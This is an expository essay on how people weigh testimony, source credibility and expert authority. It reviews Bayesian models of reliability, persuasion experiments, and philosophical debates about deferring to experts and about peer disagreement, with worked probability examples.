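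The model may also explain an old result in psychology. In a common experiment, people watch coloured poker chips come out of a bag and estimate which of several mixtures the bag contains. They usually change their estimates less than Bayes' theorem requires, which psychologists had taken as a failing. Hahn and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes people fully believe the experimenter. In many of these studies the experimenter had arranged the supposedly random draws beforehand, so a little distrust would have been right.

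### Two experiments with students

Hahn and colleagues then tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. In the first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because he has read about experiments that found no side effects. There had been either one experiment or fifty, and Dave had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Other dialogues concerned a genetically modified crop, the release date of a games console and a dress in a shop. Each student saw all four combinations of source and evidence, one per topic, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener in the dialogue should be.

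Students gave higher ratings to the reliable source and to the stronger evidence, and they rated *Science* with fifty experiments higher than the two separate effects combined would predict. The model predicts this extra boost, but the boost was small. Its test statistic (F, which compares the variation due to an effect with random variation) was 7.9, against 102 for the evidence and 248 for the source. The large effect of the source is not surprising, since *Science* and a circular email are near opposite extremes of reliability.

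The second experiment measured how much an argument changed people's own beliefs. First, 120 Cardiff undergraduates saw only the slogan for an energy drink called FIZZ and rated whether the drink would give them more energy. Then they read one of three arguments for it, supposedly from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email, and rated it again. The strong argument cited independent tests in which an ingredient improved athletes' speed and endurance, the weaker one quoted sports stars, and the weakest relied on the drink's bubbles and name.

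Overall, the better arguments and the better source changed beliefs more, and the two interacted. But the source made a statistically significant difference only for the middle argument, where the watchdog was more persuasive than the email. It made no significant difference to the strong argument or to the weakest one. (The interaction statistic printed in the paper is too large to fit the separate comparisons beside it, so the pattern deserves more trust than its apparent size.)

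Hahn and colleagues consider all of this compatible with the Bayesian account, since even a good source has little to pass on when the argument is weakest, and a strong argument may leave little room for further change. The first explanation seems fine, but the second fits less well, because the gap between the two sources in the table above widens as the evidence gets stronger. Belief should level off much lower for a circular email than for a watchdog, unless readers already trusted both almost completely. The experiment had only twenty students in each group, so it may have missed a real difference. Or the detailed test results may have made the email seem more trustworthy, which the basic calculation leaves out. Average belief did level off, at 7.6 out of 10 for the strong argument from the watchdog, but people also tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale.

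### Expertise and honesty

A source's reliability depends on both expertise (knowing the truth) and trustworthiness (telling it). *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) separates the two by turning Walton's scheme for appeals to experts into a network of probabilities in which each affects what the speaker says. In two experiments, people's ratings of such appeals broadly matched the model's predictions.

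The formula then needs four terms instead of two, one for each combination of expert or not and trustworthy or not. Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, asked 252 Americans for the probabilities that go into it. How likely is it, for example, that a completely trustworthy political expert would support a policy if the policy were good? The table gives their average answers and the belief these imply for somebody who starts at 0.50:

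| Speaker | Supports a good policy | Supports a bad policy | Belief that the policy is good, after hearing of the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy expert | 80% | 23% | 0.78 |
| Trustworthy non-expert | 58% | 42% | 0.58 |
| Untrustworthy expert | 35% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Untrustworthy non-expert | 18% | 71% | 0.20 |

On these figures, an untrustworthy expert's support is a reason to think the policy is bad. If a listener is certain that a speaker is an expert but sees only an even chance that they are trustworthy, the listener's belief that the policy is good rises to 0.58, no higher than it would for an honest amateur. This matters for credentials because a doctorate is evidence of expertise but may be little evidence of whether its holder is being honest on a particular question.

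The last row is odd because the respondents thought an untrustworthy non-expert was a better guide to what to avoid than an untrustworthy expert. One would expect the opposite, since somebody who can't tell good policies from bad ones should have trouble consistently supporting the bad ones. Perhaps the respondents treated ignorance and dishonesty as two marks against a speaker and didn't think about how the two would work together.

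Madsen then told the same people that one of five candidates in the 2016 presidential race had supported or attacked an unnamed policy. Using each person's own estimates of the candidates, the model described the average answers better than it described individual ones. It accounted for 82% of the variation in the average answers, but only 46% of the variation between individuals when the candidate supported the policy and 32% when the candidate attacked it.

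Trustworthiness can also depend on the subject. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a more recent extension, combines a source's expertise with the direction and strength of its bias. Direction matters because a company chemist's report that the company's drug works is weaker evidence than a report from the same chemist that it doesn't.

If a speaker's character affects how far their word can be trusted, criticism of it is sometimes relevant evidence. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, tested this against the pragma-dialectical view, which implies that a fallacious attack shouldn't change anyone's belief in the conclusion. They found that attacks did change people's beliefs, and that the change depended strongly on how relevant the attack was as evidence. They doubt that jurors could disregard a witness's bad character when a judge tells them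 to.

Expertise can even make a weak argument count against its conclusion. Hahn and colleagues describe a reference letter that says only that James is punctual and polite. If the writer knows his academic work well, the letter lowers the chance that he is suitable for a university place, because such a person would have mentioned anything better. The same letter from someone who barely knows him may have no effect. A specialist who defends a theory with one feeble argument may similarly harm the theory more than an amateur would, if listeners think the specialist has given the best case available.

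### When an expert says something surprising

A listener can use a source's reliability to weigh a claim, but the claim is also evidence about how reliable the source is. A stranger who says that the Earth is flat gives you good reason to doubt the next thing they say.

Collins and colleagues compare two models of this. In the first, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source tells the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Hearing a claim lowers the listener's estimate of the source's reliability if they had thought the claim less than 50% likely, and raises it if they had thought the claim more than 50% likely. The second model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, also allows for *anti-reliable* sources, who are wrong more often than chance. A listener should treat what such a source says as evidence for the opposite.

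In their experiments, people rated everyday claims from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made them. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Among 99 people, mostly recruited through a Swedish university, reliable sources raised belief by about 1.8 points and unreliable ones lowered it by about 0.7. In a repeat with 79 people recruited online, the rise was 2.2 points and the fall was 1.7. The falls support the second model, although a drug addict who recommends valium has an obvious motive as well as doubtful expertise.

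Other participants rated the source instead of the claim. In the first group, of 131 people, an expected claim raised the source's rating by about 0.5 points and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.1. In the online repeat, expected claims had the same effect, but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive, with an estimated fall of only 0.2 points and data compatible with no effect. This is possibly because the unexpected claims were less surprising to the online participants. When people from the two pools rated these claims on their own, the average was 3.0 in the first pool and 4.3 in the second. A claim rated near the middle of the scale should have little effect on its source's rating.

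In a final experiment, 416 participants were told nothing about reliability. They read that Michael had made either an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a new claim of his about a heart medicine. Those who had read the expected claim found the new one about 0.6 points more convincing. People therefore seem to carry their impression of a speaker from one claim to the next without being asked to, though the effect is modest.

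None of the participants knew that the unexpected claims were false. They had no track record for the source, so they judged it by whether its claims matched their own expectations. This is risky in expert discussion, because an expert is most useful when they know something the listener would not have guessed.

Suppose an expert with a 0.9 chance of being reliable makes a claim that the listener gives only a 0.1 chance of being true. In the coin-flip model, belief in the claim rises to 0.68, but trust in the expert falls to 0.64. The expert then makes two more claims, unrelated to the first and equally surprising, before anyone checks any of them. Belief in the second claim reaches only 0.34, and in the third 0.16. Trust in the expert is then down to 0.07, even though all three claims may be true. If someone had confirmed the first claim before the expert made the second, trust would have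 risen to 0.95 and belief in the second claim to 0.80.

The trouble comes from the listener's prior beliefs and the assumption about the coin, not from the arithmetic. In this model, trust falls when a claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source is to make it. An unreliable source that flips a coin will make any given claim half the time, so every improbable claim lowers trust. But if an unreliable source would make this claim only a tenth of the time, trust stays at 0.90 and belief in the claim rises to 0.91. Many unreliable people announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so such an announcement counts heavily against the speaker, but very few would invent an unexpected melting point for an obscure compound. Before trusting a speaker less because of a strange claim, a listener should therefore ask how likely an unreliable source would be to make it.

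A listener counts the surprise twice if they reason that an improbable claim makes the speaker unreliable, and that this unreliability makes the claim even less probable than it first seemed. The calculation above already includes the lower trust in the speaker, and belief in the first claim still rose from 0.10 to 0.68. Only an anti-reliable source should push it below 0.10.

*Interpretive Blindness* (2021) raises a more general version of this worry. A learner can follow Bayes' theorem and still rule out true testimony that an ideally rational person would accept, if nothing constrains the learner's beliefs about which sources are reliable. The proposed remedy is to learn about the sources as well, by checking whether each one is consistent, makes correct predictions and agrees with other sources. Checking predictions seems the most useful test in expert discussion, since an expert who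 has found a surprising truth will often disagree with other sources at first.

How people learn about a source's reliability also seems to matter. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, participants in the United States and Japan were more likely to accept an expert's unintuitive claim if they had seen the expert's reliability for themselves than if they had read an argument describing it. Credentials are secondhand evidence of reliability, so this suggests they may carry the least weight when an expert makes an unintuitive claim.

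Whole groups can get stuck in the same way. If two groups each distrust anyone who says what they don't expect, neither can learn from the other's experts. Anti-reliability makes this worse because each group then treats the other's evidence as support for its own view. Collins and colleagues note that simulated societies built on Olsson and Angere's model typically split into opposed groups. But the simulated members all follow the model's rules, and the experiments with real people found much smaller and less consistent losses of trust.

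### Listeners with little at stake

Persuasion researchers long held that people either think about the arguments, which psychologists call the *central route*, or rely on simple cues such as the speaker's prestige, the *peripheral route*. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports the best-known test, in which 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri heard a recorded argument that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

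Half the students learned that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it might come in ten years. Half learned that the recording was based on a report by a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it was based on a report by a local high school class. The strong version of the argument used statistics, such as a recovery in test scores at other universities. The weak version used quotations, opinions and the example of a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The table gives the students' average support for the exam, where higher scores mean more support. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

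| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, from the school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, from the commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, from the school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

For students who might have to take the exam, the quality of the arguments made an average difference of 1.1 and the source about 0.1. For those with nothing at stake, the source made a difference of 0.7 and the arguments 0.3. Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern when varying the speaker's likability and the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can notice how many arguments there are without thinking about any of them, so they always used eight arguments and varied only their quality.

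Petty and colleagues defend the second group's reliance on the source. Evaluating arguments is hard work, and people hear far more of them than they could ever examine, so it makes sense to save the effort for questions that affect them. A national commission is also more likely than a school class to be right about exams, so someone who relies on the source will often reach a sensible view with little effort. This defence works for a student with a passing opinion about a distant policy, but it is weaker for people whose judgement affects others. A journal referee loses little personally by misjudging a paper, but the job is to examine it. Saving effort therefore doesn't excuse status bias, which means judging identical work differently because of its author's prominence.

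Students with nothing at stake also saved less effort than it might seem, because they skipped only evaluating the arguments. They still sat through the whole recording, and they remembered as many of the arguments as the other students did.

The students with more at stake may not have been ideal listeners either. They responded almost identically to the strong arguments whether a national commission or a school class had compiled them. But those arguments rested on statistics about other universities that the students could not check, and in Hahn and colleagues' model, the source should matter in that situation. In the students' defence, the question was partly whether they wanted to take the exam, and a Princeton professor has no special knowledge of that.

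The students used the arguments to judge the speaker. Petty and colleagues asked them, after they had all heard the same man's voice, to rate how qualified the speaker was from 1 to 11. The commission's name raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. The arguments affected his rating more than the credential did, which is hard to explain if content and source belong to separate routes to persuasion.

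Collins and colleagues make a related objection to the two-route theory. Their participants, and those who read about FIZZ, had no personal stake in the made-up claims, so the theory predicts they would rely on simple cues, but they responded to both the content and the source. Later versions of the theory let a source serve as evidence or change how carefully people think. But where source and content both count as evidence, at least one prominent version adds their effects. On that version, the commission's name would add as much to the story about the author's friend as to the test scores.

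## When should you give way to someone who knows more than you?

Deferring is harder when you have already studied the evidence and reached a conclusion, and then learn that someone better qualified drew the opposite conclusion from it.

Suppose you answer yes-or-no questions in some field correctly 70% of the time, and an expert does so 90% of the time. Suppose too that your mistakes are independent, so the expert is no more likely to get a question wrong when you do. Out of 100 questions, you will both be right on 63 and both wrong on 3. The expert alone will be right on 27, and you alone on 7. So when you disagree, the expert is right 27 times out of 34, or 79% of the time.

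Those are odds of nearly four to one against you. Your reasons for your answer don't change the odds, because those reasons are why you are right 70% of the time, and the calculation has already counted them. To stand by your answer you need some further sign that the expert has slipped, and it has to be about four times as likely to turn up when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. The table gives the same calculation for people of different ability, always facing an expert who is right 90% of the time:

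| Your accuracy | How often you disagree | Expert is right when you disagree | Shared answer is right when you agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 42% | 86% | 93% |
| 70% | 34% | 79% | 95% |
| 80% | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 99% |

How strong a reason you need to disagree with an expert therefore depends on the gap in expertise between you, not on how eminent the expert is. Someone nearly as good as the expert needs only a modest extra reason to keep disagreeing, while a beginner needs a very strong one.

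Assuming independence favors the amateur, though, because hard questions tend to be hard for everybody. If you also get wrong every question the expert gets wrong, you will disagree on only 20 questions out of 100, and the expert will be right on all of them.

### Refusing to think for oneself

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself" (quoted in Lackey, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*), because laypeople judge an expert's subject worse than the expert does. He thought that much of our knowledge depends on appeals to experts. Hardly anyone who believes Fermat's Last Theorem could explain its proof, and people who believed only what they could check would know very little.

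Hardwig's further claim that a layperson must sometimes believe things without any evidence, so that trust in experts is blind, seems too strong. In Lackey's example, a listener may have no way to assess a forensic scientist's report on gunshot residue but can still have plenty of evidence that the scientist is reliable. Because of that evidence, the scientist's word counts as evidence about the residue.

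Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave an argument for deferring completely. Suppose you have to decide whether to sell some shares, and all you know about a financial adviser is that she gets such decisions right more often than you do. You could make up your own mind first and then give her view some extra weight whenever she disagrees, but that will only sometimes change your mind. You will make mistakes only as often as she does when you follow her, but as often as before when you stick to your own view. So you can match her record only by letting her judgement replace yours every time.

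The calculation supports him if, as he stipulates, you have no other relevant information. If you keep your own answer in a third of the 34 disputes, chosen roughly at random, you will be right 83% of the time instead of 90%.

Linda Zagzebski illustrates this by comparing people with rats. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62% of the time.

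In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski extends Raz's argument from action to belief. Her *preemption thesis* holds that when you learn what an authority believes, this becomes your reason for belief and replaces your other reasons on the question. You still have those reasons, but you don't weigh them against the authority's view. She compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it, without considering how much of a hurry you are in or what a ticket would cost. She thinks such deference is rational if you conscientiously judge that it is more likely than working out the answer yourself to give you a true belief, or one that will survive your own reflection.

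Lackey replies that Raz's argument shows, at most, that you should always adopt the expert's answer. You could do that while still weighing your own reasons, if you gave the expert's word enough weight to always outweigh them. The people watching the lights would then do exactly as well as the rats.

The two policies leave you with different levels of confidence. Someone who lets the expert's word replace everything else would be 90% sure of the answer in every case. But in the table, a person with 70% accuracy should be 95% sure if they had independently reached the same answer as the expert, and 79% sure if they had reached a different one. Preemption gives the right confidence only in the top row, where the person's own opinion is no better than a guess.

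### Outrageous claims and closed communities

Lackey also objects that preemption would make the beliefs of some plainly irrational communities rational. Somebody who grows up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive reflection better than anything they could work out alone. They may be right, because they reflect using beliefs that the group gave them. Members of more closed communities can meet Zagzebski's condition more easily.

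There are also claims that nobody should accept from anyone. In one of Lackey's examples, a pastor whom you regard as a moral authority tells you that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all your other reasons, you should believe him, whatever you know about women and men. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can make you stop regarding the speaker as an authority. If your doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life, you would be more certain that this was too many than that the doctor knew best.

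Lackey thinks this answer concedes the point. The doctor's advice seems outrageous only because of everything else you know about pills, so to reject it you have to weigh that knowledge against the doctor's word, which Zagzebski had said you shouldn't do.

Grundmann offers a better defence in *Preemptive Authority*. He argues that an expert's word replaces only your *domain-specific* reasons, those that belong to the expert's field and methods. An astronomer can predict when a comet will return much better than you can, but has no special advantage in seeing that it is there. So if a vision scientist tells you that she is invisible, you can presumably check by looking.

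Grundmann accepts that this won't let a layperson reject every outrageous claim, and he doesn't think it should. He defines an outrageous claim as one that gives you a strong impression of falsity, and true claims can also do that. Suppose an argument immediately looks invalid to a student in a first logic course, but the instructor says it is valid and hurries off without explaining. The student should believe her, even though the argument will still look invalid.

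He compares preemption to a case where you believe some widgets are red because they look red, and then a colleague tells you that they are under a red lamp. Your impression is no longer a reason to think that they are red. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because under a red lamp the widgets would look red whatever their colour, so your impression carries no information. But your judgement on the expert's question is still right 70% of the time, even after you meet a better judge.

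The strongest reason for setting your own judgement aside is that you may not weigh it honestly. Lackey herself describes someone who knows they are bad at recognising sexism and a colleague is good at it. If they treat the colleague's verdict as one more piece of evidence, the biases that made them unreliable will also affect how they weigh it. They might do better to follow a rule of always deferring to the colleague, even though someone who weighed the evidence with perfect honesty would do better still without one.

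A flat rule also has drawbacks. Someone who relies wholly on an authority has no reason to collect other evidence, and will have little else to rely on if the authority turns out to be a fraud. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a further worry about both the original and the later versions of the view. If an expert is exploiting your trust, you may need the reasons you have set aside in order to notice it.

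### Experts as advisers

Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, whose testimony is always evidence to weigh with everything else you know, though it may be strong enough to settle the matter. Jurors already do this when they hear from experts on both sides and reach their own verdict. There would be little point in having a jury if an expert's word replaced the rest of the evidence.

An adviser also has to be able to explain. Lackey describes an oncologist called Matilda, who was off duty when a patient's test results arrived. A competent colleague looked at them and told her, with no time for details, that the patient had pancreatic cancer. Matilda may know this, but Lackey thinks she isn't in a position simply to assert it to the patient as an expert, because she couldn't answer any questions about it.

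Lackey says her model also helps when experts disagree. You may be unable to tell which of them is right, but you can tell who explains the issues more clearly, listens better and is more open-minded. These are good qualities in an adviser, but they may be poor evidence of who is right. Scott Alexander found Velikovsky's pseudohistory entirely clear and convincing, and an honest specialist who keeps adding qualifications could easily seem less helpful.

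Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, also thinks that preemption leaves out part of an expert's role. He calls it "Hobbesian" and prefers a "Socratic" approach, in which the authority also helps you understand the subject better by showing you how your own reasons fit into the case for and against a view. He finds preemption especially implausible when you and the authority already agree. It seems strange that, under preemption, you should stop relying on a good reason for a belief once you learn that an expert shares that belief.

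Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, makes a similar point about people who are not quite experts. Fiona has a sore foot and is tested to see whether she has condition A or B. Irene, a talented student intern, and Phyllis, an expert physician, examine the results separately, and both say it is A. Leonard thinks Fiona should be at least slightly more confident in A than if she had heard only from Phyllis. But on the preemption thesis, Irene's opinion stops counting once Phyllis has spoken.

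A defender of preemption could count Irene as an authority too. Leonard answers by changing the story so that Fiona is also a medical student, as good as Irene. Irene then can't be Fiona's authority, yet Irene's agreement still seems to count for something. A defender could also say that Phyllis has already considered whatever Irene noticed, so listening to Irene would count the same evidence twice. That is a fair point about the test results, but Irene's reading of them is a separate check, and it is worth something unless she makes all the mistakes that Phyllis makes.

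### Is there a duty to defer?

Some defenders of preemption think that Raz's argument can't support it. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, points out that the owner of the shares can only sell or not sell, because not deciding amounts to not selling. Someone who wonders what to believe can also suspend judgement. If you believe the expert when you agree and suspend judgement when you don't, then out of 100 questions you will hold 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, compared with 10 false ones if you always defer.

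That means giving up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true one is good. A doctor choosing a dangerous treatment might accept that, but it seems too cautious for most questions.

Keren also argues that being more reliable than you isn't enough to make someone an authority. Suppose Al is nearly always wrong about some subject, and Sue, a second-year student, is wrong slightly less often. Al would be right more often if he believed Sue, but he still wouldn't be justified in believing her, because he has no reason to think she has good grounds for what she says.

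Keren defends preemption by appeal to trust. If you fill the house with hidden cameras, you don't really trust the babysitter, and Keren thinks that trusting someone's word likewise means not weighing all your other evidence as a precaution. He also argues that deferring to an authority is more than permissible, because it would be irresponsible to form the belief by weighing the evidence yourself. People do criticise laypeople who refuse to defer to scientists.

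Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks whether anything remains of this duty for those who reject preemption. He looks for a duty that wouldn't break the ordinary rules of evidence or leave people open to abusive authorities. The calculation suggests that the ordinary rules may be enough, without a separate duty of obedience. If you know that you are right 70% of the time and the expert 90%, and you know nothing else that bears on the dispute, then you misjudge the evidence if you keep believing your own answer.

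But that argument relies on the expert's average accuracy, and you want to know about one question. For this reason, *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) distinguishes expertise from authority on a particular question, which depends on how well founded the person's belief about that question is. An expert with an excellent record may have barely thought about it. So it makes sense to ask how the expert arrived at an answer, even if you couldn't judge the details.

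### Catching the expert's mistakes

Lackey observes that you could do better than always deferring by following the expert except when you know the expert is wrong. In the example, the expert makes 7 mistakes in the 34 disputes. If you recognise half of them and never reject a correct answer, you will be right 93.5% of the time. An amateur and an expert can therefore do better together than the expert alone, even though the amateur is much less accurate.

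The improvement depends heavily on there being no false alarms, because the expert is right in 27 of the disputes, and this gives you many chances to reject a correct answer. Here is what happens if you still catch half the mistakes but sometimes reject correct answers as well:

| Share of the expert's correct answers that you reject in disputes | Your overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
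| 5% | 92.2% |
| 13% | 90.0% |
| 25% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 80.0% |

The break-even point is 13%. Above that, you would do better to defer than to look for mistakes. At 50%, you are as likely to reject a correct answer as a mistaken one, so your sense of when the expert is wrong is useless.

Several things can make you think you are on the safe side of that line when you aren't. In all 34 disputes, your argument looks good to you, or you wouldn't have given that answer. The 7 cases in which you are right may therefore feel much like the 27 in which you are wrong.

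It is also hard to tell how often the expert is right. Unless someone tells you the correct answers, you will probably judge the expert's answers against your own and count every disagreement as the expert's mistake. You would then conclude that the expert is right only 66% of the time and think you had caught many errors.

Another reason is that not knowing enough can make a true claim look absurd. Grundmann imagines a rope tied tightly around the Earth's equator. If you add 12 metres to it and spread the slack evenly, how far will it stand off the ground? Most people guess almost nothing. The answer is 1.9 metres, because the height is the extra length divided by 2π, whatever the size of the Earth. Someone who didn't know this might feel certain that a mathematician who gave the right answer had made a mistake.

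Feeling certain could still be a useful signal if you were usually right when you felt it. Suppose you feel certain about a fifth of the questions and get 95% of those right. If the expert gets only 90% of them right, trusting yourself on those would raise your overall accuracy from 90% to 91%. But questions that are easy enough for you to get 95% right are probably easy for the expert too. If the expert gets 99% of them right, your certainty is not a reason to overrule the expert.

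When you think an expert has made a mistake, you are least likely to be wrong if you can check it without the expert's training. An amateur can be nearly sure that a column of figures doesn't add up, or that a cited study reports the opposite of what the expert claims.

You may also know something that the expert doesn't. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines that he has secretly been seeding the clouds. The local forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her figure or ignore her. This relies on her skill and corrects only her information, so he needs much less confidence in his own abilities than he would to overrule her forecast.

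### When the experts disagree with each other

In the bottom row of the first table, two people who are each right 90% of the time disagree on 18 questions out of 100, and each is right on half of them. Philosophers call such people *epistemic peers*, people who are about equally likely to be right on the question at issue. Elga holds that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own, which he calls the *equal weight view*.

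Elga begins by imagining that you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races. You watch a close finish and disagree about which horse won. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, just because the judgement was yours. The same would then be true of every later dispute, and after enough races you could conclude that you were the better judge, although nobody had ever told either of you who won. Elga calls this absurd. An amateur makes the same mistake when he counts his disagreements with an expert as evidence that the expert is often wrong.

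His full view also covers people who are better or worse judges than you. When an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would give yourself if you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question but took into account the circumstances of the dispute. For the person with 70% accuracy who disagrees with the 90% expert, that chance is 21%.

How far you should give way can depend heavily on the circumstances. In an example Elga takes from David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill. One gets $28 and the other $280. The first should be much more confident in their own answer, because they would have said in advance that if a friend's answer ever struck them as insane, the friend was probably wrong. But if each finds the other's answer insane, and each has been wrong about half the time when this happened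 in the past, they should consider themselves equally likely to be right.

Kelly (2011) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that this leaves out the evidence itself. He distinguishes *first-order evidence*, which bears directly on the question, from *higher-order evidence*, which concerns how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. A peer's disagreement is higher-order evidence that you may have made a mistake.

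Suppose you give a hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and your peer gives it 0.8, and the evidence you share supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5, even though only you had judged the evidence correctly. Kelly finds it even less plausible that two people could make a belief reasonable by agreeing on it. If the evidence supports 0.3 and two peers misread it as supporting 0.7 and 0.9, on this view they would split the difference at 0.8 and count as perfectly reasonable.

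Kelly thinks that even the person who judged correctly should take the other's opinion into account. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, and she is right to be practically certain of it. Then she shows it to one colleague after another, separately, and all of them say that it fails. They are mistaken, but it would be unreasonable for her to remain as certain as before. On his *total evidence view*, what she should believe depends on both the proof and her colleagues' verdicts. One dissenter should make her a little less certain. As more people weigh in, their opinions count for more and can eventually overwhelm the first-order evidence, such as the proof.

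This seems right as an account of what the evidence supports, but it is less useful to somebody in the middle of a dispute. Kelly admits that good and bad reasoning can feel the same to the person reasoning. If two opponents are told that whoever reasoned correctly should change their view less, each will think that applies to them. They can both follow Elga's rule without first settling who is right. The mathematician now has a third option, which is to write the proof in Lean and let a program check it.

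In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) thinks the equal weight view depends on the assumption that your judgement screens off the evidence, meaning that once you have judged the evidence, it no longer counts separately. If so, a dispute between peers is just one judgement against another, and neither should get more weight. But if the evidence still counts, the two judgements may roughly cancel out, leaving the evidence to break the tie.

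Weatherson argues that judgements don't screen off evidence, meaning that your evidence still counts after you've made a judgement based on it. If they did, a judgement about your first judgement would screen off the first, a third would screen off the second, and so on, leaving you with no evidence. He describes a doctor, Helen, who is twelve hours into a shift and thinks that a patient probably needs a certain drug but that more tests would be wise. She knows that doctors this far into a shift tend to be too cautious. If her judgement were all she had to go on, she should correct for that caution and prescribe the drug at once. But prescribing it without more tests would be terrible medicine, because the symptoms also fit conditions in which the drug would do harm.

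The 70/90 calculation relies on the assumption Weatherson attacks, because it reduces everything you know about a question to your yes or no answer. This does little harm when you can't judge clearly how strong your evidence is, as is usual for an amateur in a technical field, but a lot of harm when the evidence is plain. For example, if you know that a basket holds only two apples and two oranges, you shouldn't take seriously an equally clever friend who counts five pieces of fruit.

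### May you mark an opponent down for the argument in dispute?

Suppose someone you regard as your peer draws what you think is plainly the wrong conclusion from the evidence. Elga says you can't decide on that basis that they weren't your peer after all and stop worrying about the disagreement. On his view, you have to rate them while setting aside your own reasoning about the dispute, or you could dismiss anyone simply for disagreeing with you. Weatherson sees nothing wrong with downgrading them, because if you know how to read the evidence and can see somebody misreading it, you have learned something about how well they read evidence.

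A strict ban seems too strong. Specialists who read Atiyah's proof were right to lower their opinion of his current judgement because of it. But they could point to a specific fault that other readers could check, the impossible properties of the Todd function. That is very different from concluding that his judgement must be declining because they rejected his conclusion.

Elga's rule leaves more room to discount an opponent's view than it first appears to, because your reaction to their reasoning is one of the circumstances of the dispute. You can ask how often you turned out to be right in the past when an opponent's reasoning struck you as this bad. If you were nearly always right, you may discount this opponent's view. If you have never found out, you should be much more careful.

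The rule may even be too lenient in long-running disputes. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment, and what role rights play in ethics. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion. Elga welcomes this result because it means people don't have to give up every controversial opinion they hold.

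But Beth can discount Ann in the same way. Two schools of thought in a science could both follow the rule and learn nothing from each other, since each would judge the other's competence by questions on which they also disagree. Lackey raises a similar objection to Zagzebski about closed communities. The schools would need a neutral test, such as predictions that both accept as fair.

### Deferring and objecting at once

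Most of this debate is about what to believe, which is a separate question from what to say. An amateur who accepts an expert's view over their own can still have good reason to speak.

Suppose you adopt the expert's answer in all 34 disputes but explain why you had reached a different one. If the expert looks again, recognises half of the 7 mistakes and isn't talked out of any correct answers, your shared accuracy is 93.5%, the same as if you had spotted those mistakes yourself. The difference is that the expert judges which objections are good, and is likely to do that better than you.

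Of your 34 objections, 27 will be wrong and will take up some of the expert's time. Whether the objections are worth raising depends on how long each takes to answer and how much harm a mistake would do. They would be tiresome in a conversation about trivia, but few people would mind a nurse who questioned 34 doses and was right about 7.

Defenders of preemption can agree with this. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann argues against the ideal of using your own critical thinking without restriction, but you can ask an expert a question without replacing their answer with your own. Pablo Sebastian Armas asked under Cook's post where Atiyah's proof used any property of the zeta function. He could ask this without believing that he knew better than a Fields medallist, because he only had to notice that he couldn't find the step.

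If you know something the expert doesn't, you have even more reason to speak. It would be simpler for the man who seeded the clouds to tell the forecaster than to guess what she would think if she knew.

Silent deference can also mislead other people. The colleagues in Kelly's example should make the mathematician less confident because each of them examined the proof separately. If nine of them had adopted the opinion of the tenth, she would have only one independent opinion, repeated ten times. Someone who defers can avoid this by reporting both the answer they reached on their own and the answer they now believe because the expert gave it.

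The stakes are higher when you act on a belief. Weatherson discusses another of Christensen's examples, in which a doctor works out a prescription after being awake for 36 hours. Christensen thinks the doctor should be less confident in it, while Weatherson thinks the doctor may still be entitled to believe the dose is right. But they agree that somebody else should check it before the patient gets the drug.

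## How well do credentials show who is likely to be right?

The calculations about deference and Raz's argument about the financial adviser both assume that the listener knows the expert has the better record. Listeners rarely know this. They can usually see a degree, a job title and perhaps a list of publications, and have to guess from these how often the person is right.

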